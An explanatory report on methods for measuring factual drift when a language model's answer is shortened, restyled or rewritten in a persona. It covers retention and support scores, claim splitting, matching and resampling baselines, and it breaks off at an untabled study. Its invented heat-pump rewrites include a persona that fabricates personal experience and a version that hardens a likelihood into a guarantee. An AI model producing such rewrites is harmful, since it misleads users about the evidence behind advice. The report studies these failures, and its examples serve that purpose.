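# Measuring Factual Drift When a Language Model's Answer Is Compressed, Restyled or Given a Persona

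## What can change when an answer is rewritten

Factual drift is any difference between a text's claims and those of its rewritten version. It can happen to any text, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made rewriting easy and routine. People ask models to shorten reports, polish essays and put medical findings into plain words. A second instruction may also change a model's own answer before anyone reads it, by shortening it to fit a small screen or giving it a company's tone of voice. The new version can reach the same conclusion but change the claims that support it.

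In this report, the original is the text before the change, and the rewrite is the text after it. Rewriting instructions fall roughly into three types. Compression means using fewer words. Restyling means writing in a different manner, such as in plain language or a more confident tone. Adopting a persona means writing as a particular speaker, with a background and a way of talking. The types overlap, since a plain-language version is often shorter and a persona always involves a style.

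A claim is one statement that could be true or false on its own. It includes its qualifications, so "sales rose in May" and "sales probably rose in May" are different claims. A supporting claim gives a reason for an answer's conclusion or limits that conclusion.

### An invented example

Suppose the manager of a small office asks a model whether to replace the gas boiler with a heat pump. The reply below and the trial it describes are invented.

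> A heat pump would probably lower your office's running costs. In a trial of 40 offices that replaced gas boilers with heat pumps, heating bills fell by an average of roughly 18 percent in the first year, and maintenance cost about the same as before. The savings were smaller in poorly insulated buildings, and the trial included no building larger than 2,000 square metres. The winter during the trial was unusually mild, and electricity has become more expensive since then.

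The answer makes eight claims, one per sentence. The first is the conclusion, the next three give reasons to believe it (the trial's size, the average saving and the maintenance cost), and the last four qualify it.

An instruction to be brief might produce this:

> A heat pump would probably lower your office's running costs. In a trial of 40 offices that replaced gas boilers with heat pumps, heating bills fell by an average of roughly 18 percent in the first year, and maintenance cost about the same as before.

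An instruction to sound confident might produce this:

> A heat pump will lower your office's running costs. In a trial, 40 offices replaced gas boilers with heat pumps and cut their heating bills by roughly 18 percent on average in the first year. Maintenance cost about the same as before. Poorly insulated buildings saved less. The trial included no building larger than 2,000 square metres, the winter was unusually mild, and electricity has become more expensive since then.

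And an instruction to answer as a cheerful heating engineer might produce this:

> Good news! A heat pump would probably bring your office's running costs down. I've fitted dozens of them in offices like yours, and not one customer has asked for the old boiler back. In one trial, 40 offices swapped gas boilers for heat pumps, and their heating bills dropped by roughly 18 percent on average in the first year, while maintenance cost about the same as before. Poorly insulated buildings saved less, though. None of the offices was over 2,000 square metres, the winter was unusually mild, and electricity prices have gone up since then.

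All three rewrites still recommend the heat pump. Every statement in the short version comes from the original, but it omits the one sentence that should make a manager with a draughty building hesitate. The confident version keeps all seven supporting claims but presents the conclusion as a guarantee instead of a likelihood. The engineer's version keeps all eight claims but adds two about installations and customers that never existed. Its phrase "offices like yours" also weakens the caveat about building size by suggesting experience with buildings of a size the trial didn't cover.

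In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote the user's side of existing chatbot conversations in the voices of synthetic personas and had a model write new replies. Their final check screened each conversation for six kinds of failure, including invented experience of this kind, which they called "fabricated personal experience".

### Omission, distortion and addition

The short version shows omission, where the rewrite leaves out a claim made in the original. The confident version shows distortion, where the rewrite changes a claim's number, scope, cause or degree of certainty. The engineer's version shows addition, where the rewrite makes a claim that the original neither states nor implies.

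Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) used this division in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorting errors into deletion, substitution and insertion. In one invented example, a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes a shelter with 200 of each. They also graded each change by whether the sentence kept its main idea. In a test sample from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors had rewritten for weaker readers, 42.9 percent of sentence pairs had a deletion that lost the main idea, and 0.8 percent had a substitution that did. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers compared single sentences, so a detail that an editor moved to a neighbouring sentence would count as deleted. Still, people also drop claims when they write for a simpler reading level.

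A rewrite can drop words from a claim without dropping the claim itself. Devaraj and colleagues give the example of a licence that lets users add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence leaves out those four words, which extends the permission to the unmodified version as well. They class this as a deletion, which is correct at the level of words. At the level of claims it is a distortion, because the permission remains but is broader. In the heat-pump answer, leaving out the sentence about insulation is an omission, while leaving out only the word "probably" would distort the conclusion.

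Real rewrites seldom change only one thing. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) altered one qualifier in each of 80 passages and had a model reword the rest, with instructions to keep all other facts and qualifications. A closer look at 24 of the results found a possible further change in 20. In one, the planned change made an approximate ratio exact, but an inference about the structure of the universe also became categorical.

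### A test of sameness

Identifying a distortion requires telling a changed claim from a reworded one. Two statements make different claims if some situation or piece of evidence would fit one and not the other. One passage in Kaliutau's study reports that a mineral inclusion holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water by weight, and the planted edit changes "roughly" to "exactly". If the true value were 1.49 percent, the original could still be true but the edited version would be false, so the claims differ whatever the inclusion actually holds. Similarly, changing "may persist" to "will persist" rules out the possibility that an effect vanishes, and changing "often" to "always" rules out exceptions.

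In logic, one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Exactly 1.5 percent" entails "roughly 1.5 percent", but not the other way round. Two statements make the same claim when each entails the other. If the original entails the rewrite but the rewrite does not entail the original, the rewrite has only weakened or left out something. If the rewrite rules out a situation that the original allowed, it has added a claim. The confident heat-pump version adds one because "will" rules out a year in which the office's costs don't fall, while "probably would" allows for it.

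In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had people apply much the same test. A model rewrote claims from scientific papers under various style instructions, always with an order to leave the facts alone, and four researchers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. When in doubt, they were to imagine checking both versions against a table or figure and ask whether any possible evidence could support one but not the other. By this standard, "20% better" differs from "approximately 20% better", which covers a wider range of values, and 20 percent differs from 20.0001 percent. Calling the method "fantastic" does not change the meaning, because no table could show that it was not.

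The annotators found the meaning intact in 81.8 percent of their judgments, but they did not agree well on where it had changed. One annotator saw a change in 4.7 percent of cases and another in 32.7 percent. On the 109 claims that two annotators judged, they agreed 78.9 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most answers were "same meaning".

The guidelines may have contributed. They treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim in a different tone. But a method that wins nine comparisons out of ten arguably outperforms its rival without doing so consistently, so the guidelines' own test, which asks about possible evidence, would separate the two claims. Researchers disagree most often about whether changing a hedge changes the claim, and Kaliutau would count a change from "may" to "will" as a clear change of claim.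 The test also works poorly for mathematics. Two true theorems are true in every situation, so the test cannot distinguish them, even though a rewrite that replaced one with the other would have drifted.

### Drift and falsehood

The sameness test compares a rewrite with the original answer, regardless of whether either is true. Suppose the heat-pump trial followed 45 offices, but the model's answer mistakenly said 40. A rewrite that says 45 has drifted even though it corrects the error, because only repeating the wrong number would be faithful to the answer.

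In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished between faithful and factual summaries. A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. One BBC article in their data was about a candidate for mayor of London and didn't give the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct. They called this a factual hallucination, meaning correct information that is not in the document.

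Researchers disagree about whether a summary should include correct information that is missing from its source. Maynez and colleagues (2020) noted the lack of consensus and came down in favour, arguing that a good summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), a paper on hospital records, leans the other way because unsupported information makes a system less transparent even when it is correct. The disagreement is partly about readers. Someone reading about an election loses nothing by learning the year it was held, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes needs to know what the notes contain, and a plausible addition hides that. Maynez and colleagues also found a reason for caution, since over 90 percent of the added material in their systems' summaries was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete,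 so the figure is not a guide to current ones.

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) later separated the two kinds of error more formally. It treats the source and the simplified text as two sets of facts, and it puts false facts that contradict the source in one category and those that contradict only general knowledge in another.

An evaluator can detect drift without knowing the truth, which is often out of reach. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report in which an enlarged space behind the breastbone was "possibly explained by" chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses. A model asked to paraphrase the sentence attributed the space to lung disease outright. The patient may well have had the disease, but the radiologist had not committed to that diagnosis, and anyone can see this by comparing the two sentences,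 without examining the patient. The paraphrase changed the expressed certainty, or how sure the text sounds, which is separate from how likely the diagnosis is to be correct.

A drift score alone is not enough to judge whether a rewrite is good, because a faithful copy of a bad answer can also have a low score.

### Rewriting an answer and answering afresh

A model can produce a cheerful answer about heat pumps by rewriting a finished answer, or by answering the question from scratch with an instruction to be cheerful. Users may not notice the difference, but only a rewritten answer has an original to drift from. If the model wrote the cheerful answer from scratch, an evaluator who compares it with a plain answer to the same question is comparing two separate answers.

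Answering under a restriction can give very different results from answering freely and then rewriting to meet it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models ten questions and a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or the word "the". They then had the same models answer freely and rewrite the result to meet the restriction. The figures below give the length of the restricted answers as a share of the unrestricted ones.

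| Model | Answering afresh under the restriction | Answering freely, then rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |

So the models could write long answers without commas, but mostly did not when they were given the ban at the start. Ordinary style instructions had a similar but milder effect. A request for a professional tone put no limit on length or detail, yet a model judge (a language model that grades texts) rated the fresh answers 12.6 percent less comprehensive for Llama and 20.2 percent less for Qwen.

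But length is only a rough guide to content. In a separate check on eight questions, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a model list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and look for them in the restricted one. Answers written afresh under a restriction contained 49.8 percent of the claims. When bullet points were banned, the answers were 89 percent as long as the unrestricted ones but contained only 58 percent of the claims. The high figures for rewriting in the table measure length, so they don't show how many claims the rewritten answers kept.

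The 49.8 percent figure also shouldn't be read as the share of claims that survives a change of style, because a model that answers the same question twice with no style instruction will pick somewhat different facts each time. A comparison of fresh answers has to subtract this difference, called the resampling baseline, before attributing the rest to style. A comparison between a rewrite and its original needs no such correction, because the rewriter was given the claims.

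Some systems mix the two designs. The pipeline of Doan and colleagues rewrites the user's messages to make the same request in a different style. About three in four rewrites kept exactly the same request under a strict check for added content, dropped content and changes of scope. The assistant's replies are new answers to the restyled messages, so a measure of drift would be misleading for them, though it makes sense for the user's messages.

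### Text by people and text by models

Much of the evidence on drift comes from rewrites of text that people wrote, such as the radiology reports, the BBC articles and the Newsela stories. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' complaints about banks and other financial firms in 36 social styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. Two other models compared the originals with the rewrites and still flagged changes to amounts, events, certainty and responsibility. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and found that models significantly changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. Fewer studies use model-written originals, such as the passages that Kaliutau edited.

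The method is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the original, because it only involves finding the claims in two texts and checking which ones match. The original can be a consumer's complaint or a chatbot's answer about heat pumps.

The rates of these changes may differ for model answers. The models that Belem and colleagues tested altered the certainty of scientific findings more often than that of radiology sentences, though people wrote both, so the rate depends on the kind of text. Model answers also differ from human writing in how they hedge and order their points, and a model may alter these features more or less often than it alters a radiologist's prose. The label "human-written" has also become less reliable. Wu and colleagues point out that some of the published claims they used may already have been processed by a model.

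## Comparing two versions claim by claim

The most direct way to measure factual drift is to list the claims in both texts and compare the lists. An evaluator splits the original and the rewrite into claims, restores any context a claim needs to make sense by itself, and looks for each claim in the other text. The evaluator then gives each claim a label, such as unchanged, altered, missing or new, and counts the labels to get the scores.

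The method comes from fact-checking. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluated short biographies of 183 people written by three commercial AI systems. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT's average was 58.3 percent. Whole sentences would have been too large a unit, because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

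To measure drift, an evaluator checks the rewrite's claims against the original answer instead of Wikipedia. But this kind of score ignores whatever a text leaves out, and Min and colleagues noted that a system can raise it by stating fewer facts. A rewrite that kept only one sentence of a long answer would score 100 percent. The evaluator therefore also has to check the original's claims against the rewrite.

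### Retention and support

Suppose the original makes *n* claims and the rewrite makes *m*. The two basic scores are:

> claim retention = (number of the original's claims that the rewrite still makes) ÷ *n*
>
> claim support = (number of the rewrite's claims that the original states or implies) ÷ *m*

Retention and support are each a mean of ones and zeros, with one entry per claim. Fact-checking researchers call them recall and precision, respectively. Omissions lower retention, additions lower support, and a distortion can lower either or both.

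The harmonic mean combines the two into one number:

> combined score = 2 × retention × support ÷ (retention + support)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. A rewrite that keeps one claim in eight and invents nothing has a retention of 0.125 and a support of 1. The ordinary average is 0.56, which looks acceptable, but the harmonic mean is 0.22. A single number still can't show whether a rewrite dropped claims or invented them, so it is best to report retention and support alongside the harmonic mean.

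Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, used both directions to evaluate a system that adds material to an existing document. They took 599 English Wikipedia articles and had a model add information from articles on the same subjects in other languages. They split recall into retained recall, the share of the English article's claims that the revised article still makes, and added recall, the share of the foreign articles' claims that the revised article now makes. Precision is the share of the new sentences' claims that the foreign articles support.

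The method scored 0.950 on retained recall, 0.891 on added recall and 0.878 on precision. A simpler method, which showed the model the raw foreign text, retained almost as much (0.946) but added far less (0.716). The model left most of the wording in these volunteer-written encyclopedia articles unchanged, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a full restyling would keep.

A second experiment by Martin and Van Durme shows why the list of claims has to come from the original. A model updated reports as new documents arrived, and "retained" recall counted facts from the first batch of documents, whether or not the first report had mentioned them. In one setting, the first report contained 45.3 percent of those facts and the updated report contained 85.6 percent, partly because the later documents repeated some of them. A rewrite cannot retain more than its original contained, so the score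 measured how well the reports covered their sources, not drift.

### Scoring the heat-pump answer

Suppose the cheerful heating engineer from the earlier example has to be brief:

> Good news! A heat pump would probably bring your office's running costs down. I've fitted dozens of them, and not one customer has asked for the old boiler back. In one trial, 40 offices swapped gas boilers for heat pumps, and their heating bills dropped by exactly 18 percent on average in the first year. Maintenance cost about the same as before.

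"Good news!" doesn't count as a claim because it can't be true or false in the relevant sense. The rest makes six claims, which correspond to the original's eight as follows.

| Claim in the original | Claim in the rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A heat pump would probably lower running costs | Same | Unchanged |
| The trial covered 40 offices that replaced gas boilers | Same | Unchanged |
| Bills fell by roughly 18 percent on average in the first year | Bills fell by exactly 18 percent on average in the first year | Strengthened |
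| Maintenance cost about the same | Same | Unchanged |
| Savings were smaller in poorly insulated buildings | None | Missing |
| No building was larger than 2,000 square metres | None | Missing |
| The winter was unusually mild | None | Missing |
| Electricity has become more expensive | None | Missing |
| None | The speaker has fitted dozens of heat pumps | Invented |
| None | No customer has asked for the old boiler back | Invented |

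Three claims are unchanged, so under a strict rule retention is 3/8 and support is 3/6, with a harmonic mean of 0.43. If the strengthened claim counts as a match, retention is 4/8, support is 4/6 and the harmonic mean is 0.57. A check of the conclusion alone would give the rewrite a perfect score of 1.

A third way to count is to test entailment separately in each direction, as automatic checkers can. "Exactly 18 percent" entails "roughly 18 percent" but not the reverse, so retention is 4/8 and support is 3/6. This method improves on the strict rule by distinguishing strengthened claims, which lower only support, from weakened claims, which lower only retention. All three pairs of scores are defensible, so a published score means little without its matching rule.

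The strict rule gives these results for the new rewrite and the three earlier ones:

| Rewrite | Retention | Support | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short version | 4/8 | 4/4 | 0.67 |
| Confident version | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| Engineer, full length | 8/8 | 8/10 | 0.89 |
| Engineer, brief | 3/8 | 3/6 | 0.43 |

The confident version and the full-length engineer version score almost the same, although the first turned a likelihood into a guarantee and the second invented a career. The confident version loses only one point in eight for changing the answer's most important claim.

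### Weighting claims by importance

Min and colleagues gave every fact the same weight and stated this openly as an assumption. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dropped it. They had a model judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then added:

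> importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

The evaluator chooses α and β to set how much each rating matters. Jafari and colleagues applied the weights to facts from retrieved web pages and reference texts, but the formula works equally well with the claims of an original answer:

> weighted retention = (total importance of the retained claims) ÷ (total importance of all the original's claims)

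Suppose a judge gives the heat-pump conclusion, the average saving and the insulation caveat 5 on both scales. The electricity price gets 4, the mild winter 3, and the trial's size, the maintenance cost and the building size get 2 each. With α and β both at one half, the weights add up to 5. A rewrite that drops only the building size then scores 4.75/5, or 0.95, and one that drops only the insulation caveat scores 4/5, or 0.80, although plain retention is 0.875 for both. Weighting lowers the brief engineer's score under the strict rule from 0.375 to 0.30, because the claims it lost or changed have a higher average weight than the ones it kept.

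The weights depend on the judge's assumptions about the reader, which may be wrong. If the reader manages a 3,000-square-metre office, they would need the building-size caveat more than almost anything else in the answer, but a judge who sees only the question cannot know that. The formula also gives no weight to a claim with the lowest rating on both scales, so a rewrite could delete or falsify that claim without penalty.

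In tests of six models from 2024 and 2025, Jafari and colleagues found that answers covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full set of relevant ones. If rewriters behave the same way, weighted retention will usually be higher than plain retention, which is a reason to publish both. The results also show how length affects recall and precision. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact, and GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4 against 42.6 percent), but its precision was ten points lower.

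### How finely to split

All these scores depend on what counts as one claim, and there is no natural unit. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared three splitting systems on a statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, which produces subject-relation-object triples, reduced this to the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and put the date and the exclusion in separate triples. VeriScore kept everything in one sentence. RefChecker's population claim is wrong for other years and for France as a whole, while a wrong date would make VeriScore's whole sentence false.

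The heat-pump answer has the same problem. A fine split of the claim about savings gives "bills fell", "the fall was 18 percent", "the figure is an average", "the figure is approximate" and "the period was the first year". The engineer's "exactly" contradicts only one of these five, so the rewrite appears to have kept 80 percent of the claim. A coarse split would treat the whole sentence about the trial as one claim. A strict checker would reject the trial's size and the maintenance cost along with the altered figure, and a lenient one might pass everything because most of it matches. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly made the lenient error, treating a statement with several parts as one unit and accepting it on partial evidence.

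TriQua stores a core claim with its qualifiers attached and scores each part separately. The altered saving would lose one unit for "roughly" and keep credit for the rest. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, the average error relative to human annotators' scores was 0.082 with this method and 0.092 when each claim and its qualifiers counted as one unit. But the annotators had counted small atomic facts, which favours a fine-grained method. Partial credit is also less suitable for drift than for fact-checking, since a changed qualifier may be a rewrite's only error.

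Splitting text into very small claims can also lead to the same information being counted twice. TriQua extracted "played for Corinthians" twice from a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies at Corinthians, once for each trophy. Liu and colleagues remove such duplicates before counting. Without that step, a rewrite that dropped the club's name would lose two points for one omission.

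The number of claims extracted from the same text varies widely between systems. From the same 200 GPT-4 answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore extracted 10,686. A retention of 0.8 under one system is therefore not comparable with 0.8 under the other, and both versions of a text should go through the same system.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting claims helps. When Liu and colleagues checked short claims against supplied evidence, a model that judged each claim whole did slightly better than the best splitting method and clearly better than a method based on triples. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence mixed and found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. A direct comparison may be safer for a one-sentence rewrite, but a long answer needs to be split somehow, if only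 to show where it changed.

To check a split, *DecMetrics* (2025) joins the claims back together and has a model estimate the probability that they entail the original text. A low probability suggests that the split lost something. Asking a model to repair a bad split is less dependable. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that the repair can create new compound claims while removing old ones.

### Restoring context

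A claim cut out of its paragraph often stops making sense. In the instructions that Martin and Van Durme gave their splitter, a sentence about the 2019 Notre-Dame fire becomes six claims, including "The fire broke out in the roof space", which no longer identifies the fire. Most systems therefore add a step that replaces pronouns and supplies missing names, places and dates.

Restoring a claim's missing context can add too little or too much. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs the words "In the US" before anyone can check it. But between 1.7 and 9.6 percent of the restorations in its experiments added more than the claim needed. If a claim with surplus detail fails a check, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the claim or the detail is wrong. Some gaps can't be filled correctly because the text itself is ambiguous. *Towards Effective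 Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming that a model can always resolve it.

When measuring drift, a bad restoration is worse than an untidy one because it can hide the changes the evaluator is looking for. If the splitter has access to the original while splitting the rewrite, it may put back a "roughly" that the rewrite left out. It may also add a missing date from general knowledge. The splitter should process each text separately, with instructions to use only that text. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids adding context to the pieces. It uses them to find relevant passages, then scores those passages against the full claim.

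Martin and Van Durme measured how often splitting goes wrong. Their sources were in many languages, so they compared several orders of splitting and translating. They then used a checker to test whether the source sentence supported each resulting claim. Below, "not in source" refers to the category they call "hallucinated."

| Strategy | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Not in source | Undetermined |
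|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text into English claims | 175,267 | 88.7% | 0.7% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Translate with a translation model, then split | 431,098 | 79.8% | 2.3% | 16.8% | 1.1% |
| Translate with a language model, then split | 451,333 | 84.4% | 1.0% | 13.2% | 1.4% |
| Split in the source language, then translate | 376,331 | 89.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Split directly into English claims | 357,460 | 89.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

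Translating before splitting did worst, because the translation's errors carried over into the claims. The table doesn't compare fine splits with coarse ones. The English row is the most useful for measuring drift. English needed no translation, yet one claim in ten still had no basis in its sentence, so an untouched copy of a text, checked the same way, would get a claim support of about 0.89. Some of the shortfall may not be error, because the splitter was given the whole paragraph while the checking instructions included only the sentence. A name correctly restored from the previous sentence would therefore look invented.

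### Matching and labelling

Once both lists exist, the evaluator has to decide which claims correspond. One way that takes little compute is embedding similarity. A model turns each claim into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The evaluator picks a threshold and counts every pair above it as a match.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows researchers which claims in a model's answer match claims in the source papers, and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. In tests of how well the system extracted claims, two claims counted as a match only if their similarity was above 0.9, which the paper treats as close to equivalence. The live interface uses a model to match claims instead, because similarity alone can produce false links.

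In the extraction test, PaperTrail recovered 88 percent of the claims that annotators had marked in biomedical abstracts, but only 63 percent of its own claims matched one of theirs. Martin-Boyle and colleagues examined the unmatched claims and found that most were valid. The annotators had marked whole sentences, and the system had split them into smaller claims. An evaluator who split an original by hand and its rewrite by machine would also find unmatched claims, and might mistake them for claims the rewrite had invented.

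A high similarity threshold does not guarantee that two claims agree. The blog post *claim edit distance* compares a passage about Leonardo DiCaprio's first major film role, in 1993, with a false version that moves it to 1991. The two claims about the year had a similarity of 0.904, above the post's threshold of 0.85. The pair would also pass a threshold of 0.9, although values from different embedding models are not strictly comparable. Five of the false version's six claims had a match, as many as in a faithful paraphrase that only swapped in synonyms. The method was also too strict in one case. The claim that the film came out in 1993 follows from two of the original's claims together, but it counted as unsupported because the similarity was only 0.77.

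A model judge with a clear rule can avoid both mistakes. Jafari and colleagues told theirs to count a fact as covered only if a careful reader who had only the answer would be confident that the fact was true. The judge may combine several sentences, which would handle the film's release date, but it must reject a fact that is merely compatible with the answer.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a test with explicit comparisons of details. The researchers studied attempts to get false statements past automatic fact-checkers by rewording them, and needed to know whether each rewording still made the false statement. AtomEval stores a claim as a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers such as negation, time, place and quantity. It checks whether the rewrite entails each of the original's claims, and separately compares the details it can recover, such as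 dates, quantities and words like "only". A rewrite passes only if every claim survives. This is stricter than retention, which is an average, because any rewrite with a retention below 1 would fail.

AtomEval also labels how a rewrite changed the claim. One of the false statements is "Danger UXB is a desk", although *Danger UXB* is a British television series. The rewrite "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" is labeled scope loss because it makes the claim more general. "Danger UXB is a television series" is labeled evidence drift, even though it is true, because it replaces the original claim with one that the evidence supports. Two more labels apply to rewrites that pass but add material, one for additions that the evidence supports and one for additions that it doesn't.

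On 400 pairs labelled by two experts, AtomEval's pass-or-fail verdict was right 87.5 percent of the time. Most of its mistakes were lenient: the experts had rejected about 19 percent of the rewrites it passed. For a variant that judged each claim as a whole, about 40 percent of passes were wrong. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result on short claims, but many of these rewrites altered or weakened a claim while staying close to its subject, and a part-by-part check may help most in such cases. AtomEval's scope-loss label was almost always correct when applied, but it missed 28 percent of the cases the experts found, so a count of these labels is better read as a minimum.

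Even perfect matching misses some changes. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. For example, the full-length engineer's phrase "offices like yours" weakens the caveat about building size, but the caveat still counts as unchanged.

### The resampling baseline

Imperfect splitting and matching can produce apparent drift where there is none, so a rewrite's drift score needs a baseline, which comes from comparing the original with itself. Martin and Van Durme turned the claims of the English Wikipedia articles into questions and had seven models answer them from the text. On average, the models got 92.0 percent right with the original article and 87.7 percent with the revised one. The revision therefore accounts for only about four of the 12 points lost.

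A styled answer that a model writes from scratch needs the resampling baseline instead, and two unstyled answers to the same prompt can differ greatly. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times and listed the names in each report, including companies, products and hacker groups. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both. The median was 0.12. If two reports contain the same number of names, this means that about 21 percent of the names in one also appear in the other. Had the second report been written in a cheerful style, an evaluator without the resampling baseline could have wrongly attributed the loss of about four in five names to that style.

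This case is extreme because each run searched the web afresh, the prompt was open-ended, and the comparison was of names rather than claims. But shorter answers vary too. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), several models answered the same clinical questions three times under identical settings. GPT-4.1 mini's answers contained 539 to 570 claims per run, and 44.4 to 51.2 percent of them counted as covered by a quotation. A five-point gap between two styles could easily arise by chance in such a setting.

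To find the baseline, an evaluator generates several unstyled answers to each question and measures the retention between pairs of them. The effect of style is then the difference between two averages:

> style effect = (retention between two unstyled answers) − (retention between an unstyled answer and a styled one)

Suppose a second plain answer about heat pumps repeats five of the first answer's eight claims, and a cheerful answer repeats four. Three of the cheerful answer's four omissions would probably have occurred even without the change in tone. One pair of answers is weak evidence, so the evaluator has to average over many pairs.

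The baseline has to come from the same questions as the styled answers. *Ask Again* (2026) compares the recommendation lists that AI search tools give, and subtracts each tool's agreement with itself before comparing the tools. Differences between prompts explained about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, tool and country together explained less than 5 percent. Some questions produce no noise, so the whole difference between the tools is real. For example, when asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, and Perplexity named the same three other sports every time.

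*JudgeSense* (2026) applies the same logic to model judges, and its mathematics shows what the subtraction leaves. Suppose a judge answers yes or no, with an 80 percent chance of yes under one wording of the instructions and a 60 percent chance under another. Two runs with the first wording agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two runs with the second agree 52 percent of the time, for an average of 60. One run with each wording agrees 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The raw disagreement is 44 percent, but the wording is responsible for only four points of it. In general, if *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each response under the two wordings, the change in agreement is:

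> −½ × the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over all possible responses

This is below zero whenever the two sets of probabilities differ at all. Almost any change of instructions will have some effect, so a test with a large enough sample will find that style changes the content of an answer. The size of the effect is therefore more useful to know than whether there is one. The calculation also uses the agreement within each condition. An evaluator of styled answers should do the same, because a persona may make a model's answers more varied without favouring any particular claims.

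Subtracting the baseline doesn't separate the effect of style from the effect of length. A cheerful answer half as long as a plain one will contain fewer of its claims just because it is shorter. To isolate the effect of tone, an evaluator can compare the cheerful answer with plain answers written to the same word limit.

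## What word overlap and similarity scores miss

Splitting two texts into claims and matching the claims takes many calls to a language model, and every step can introduce errors. Many researchers instead compare the texts directly with word overlap and similarity scores, which take almost no computation. A rewrite can score well on all of these measures and still change what the original claimed.

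### What each score computes

ROUGE, a family of scores for grading summaries, counts the words that two texts share. One member, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has *L* words, the original has *n* and the rewrite has *m*, then:

> ROUGE-L = 2 × *L* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

ROUGE-L scores a distortion of the heat-pump answer's first sentence far above a faithful paraphrase. The original sentence, "A heat pump would probably lower your office's running costs", has ten words. The confident version replaced "would probably" with "will". Eight of its nine words are in the shared series, so it scores 16/19, or 0.84. A faithful paraphrase such as "Your office would probably be cheaper to run with a heat pump" scores only 6/22, or 0.27, because its longest shared series is "a heat pump".

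BERTScore can match synonyms. It uses a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. For each token in the original, the evaluator finds the most similar token in the rewrite, and the average of these similarities is a form of recall. Matching each token in the rewrite to the original gives precision, and published figures are usually the harmonic mean of the two. The paraphrase should score higher than under ROUGE-L because "cheaper" can match "lower". But one wrong word among hundreds barely changes the average.

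Embedding similarity uses a single vector for each whole text. If the vectors are *u* and *v*, then:

> cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

A symmetric similarity score stays the same if the original and the rewrite are swapped, so it can't distinguish omissions from additions the way claim retention and claim support do.

The simplest check calculates the share of the original's numbers that reappear in the rewrite. The heat-pump answer contains 40, 18 and 2,000. The short version keeps two of the three, and the missing 2,000 reveals the lost caveat about building size. The check can't detect the loss of the insulation caveat, which contains no number. The confident version and the full-length engineer's version both keep all three numbers and score 100%.

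### Four checks on rewritten abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) combined several of these checks in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They were testing software that detects AI-written text and wanted to know whether their rewritten test texts had kept the originals' content. The originals were 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Each of 23 models condensed every abstract into bullet points, then wrote a new abstract from the bullet points alone. The table gives the lowest and highest of the models' averages.

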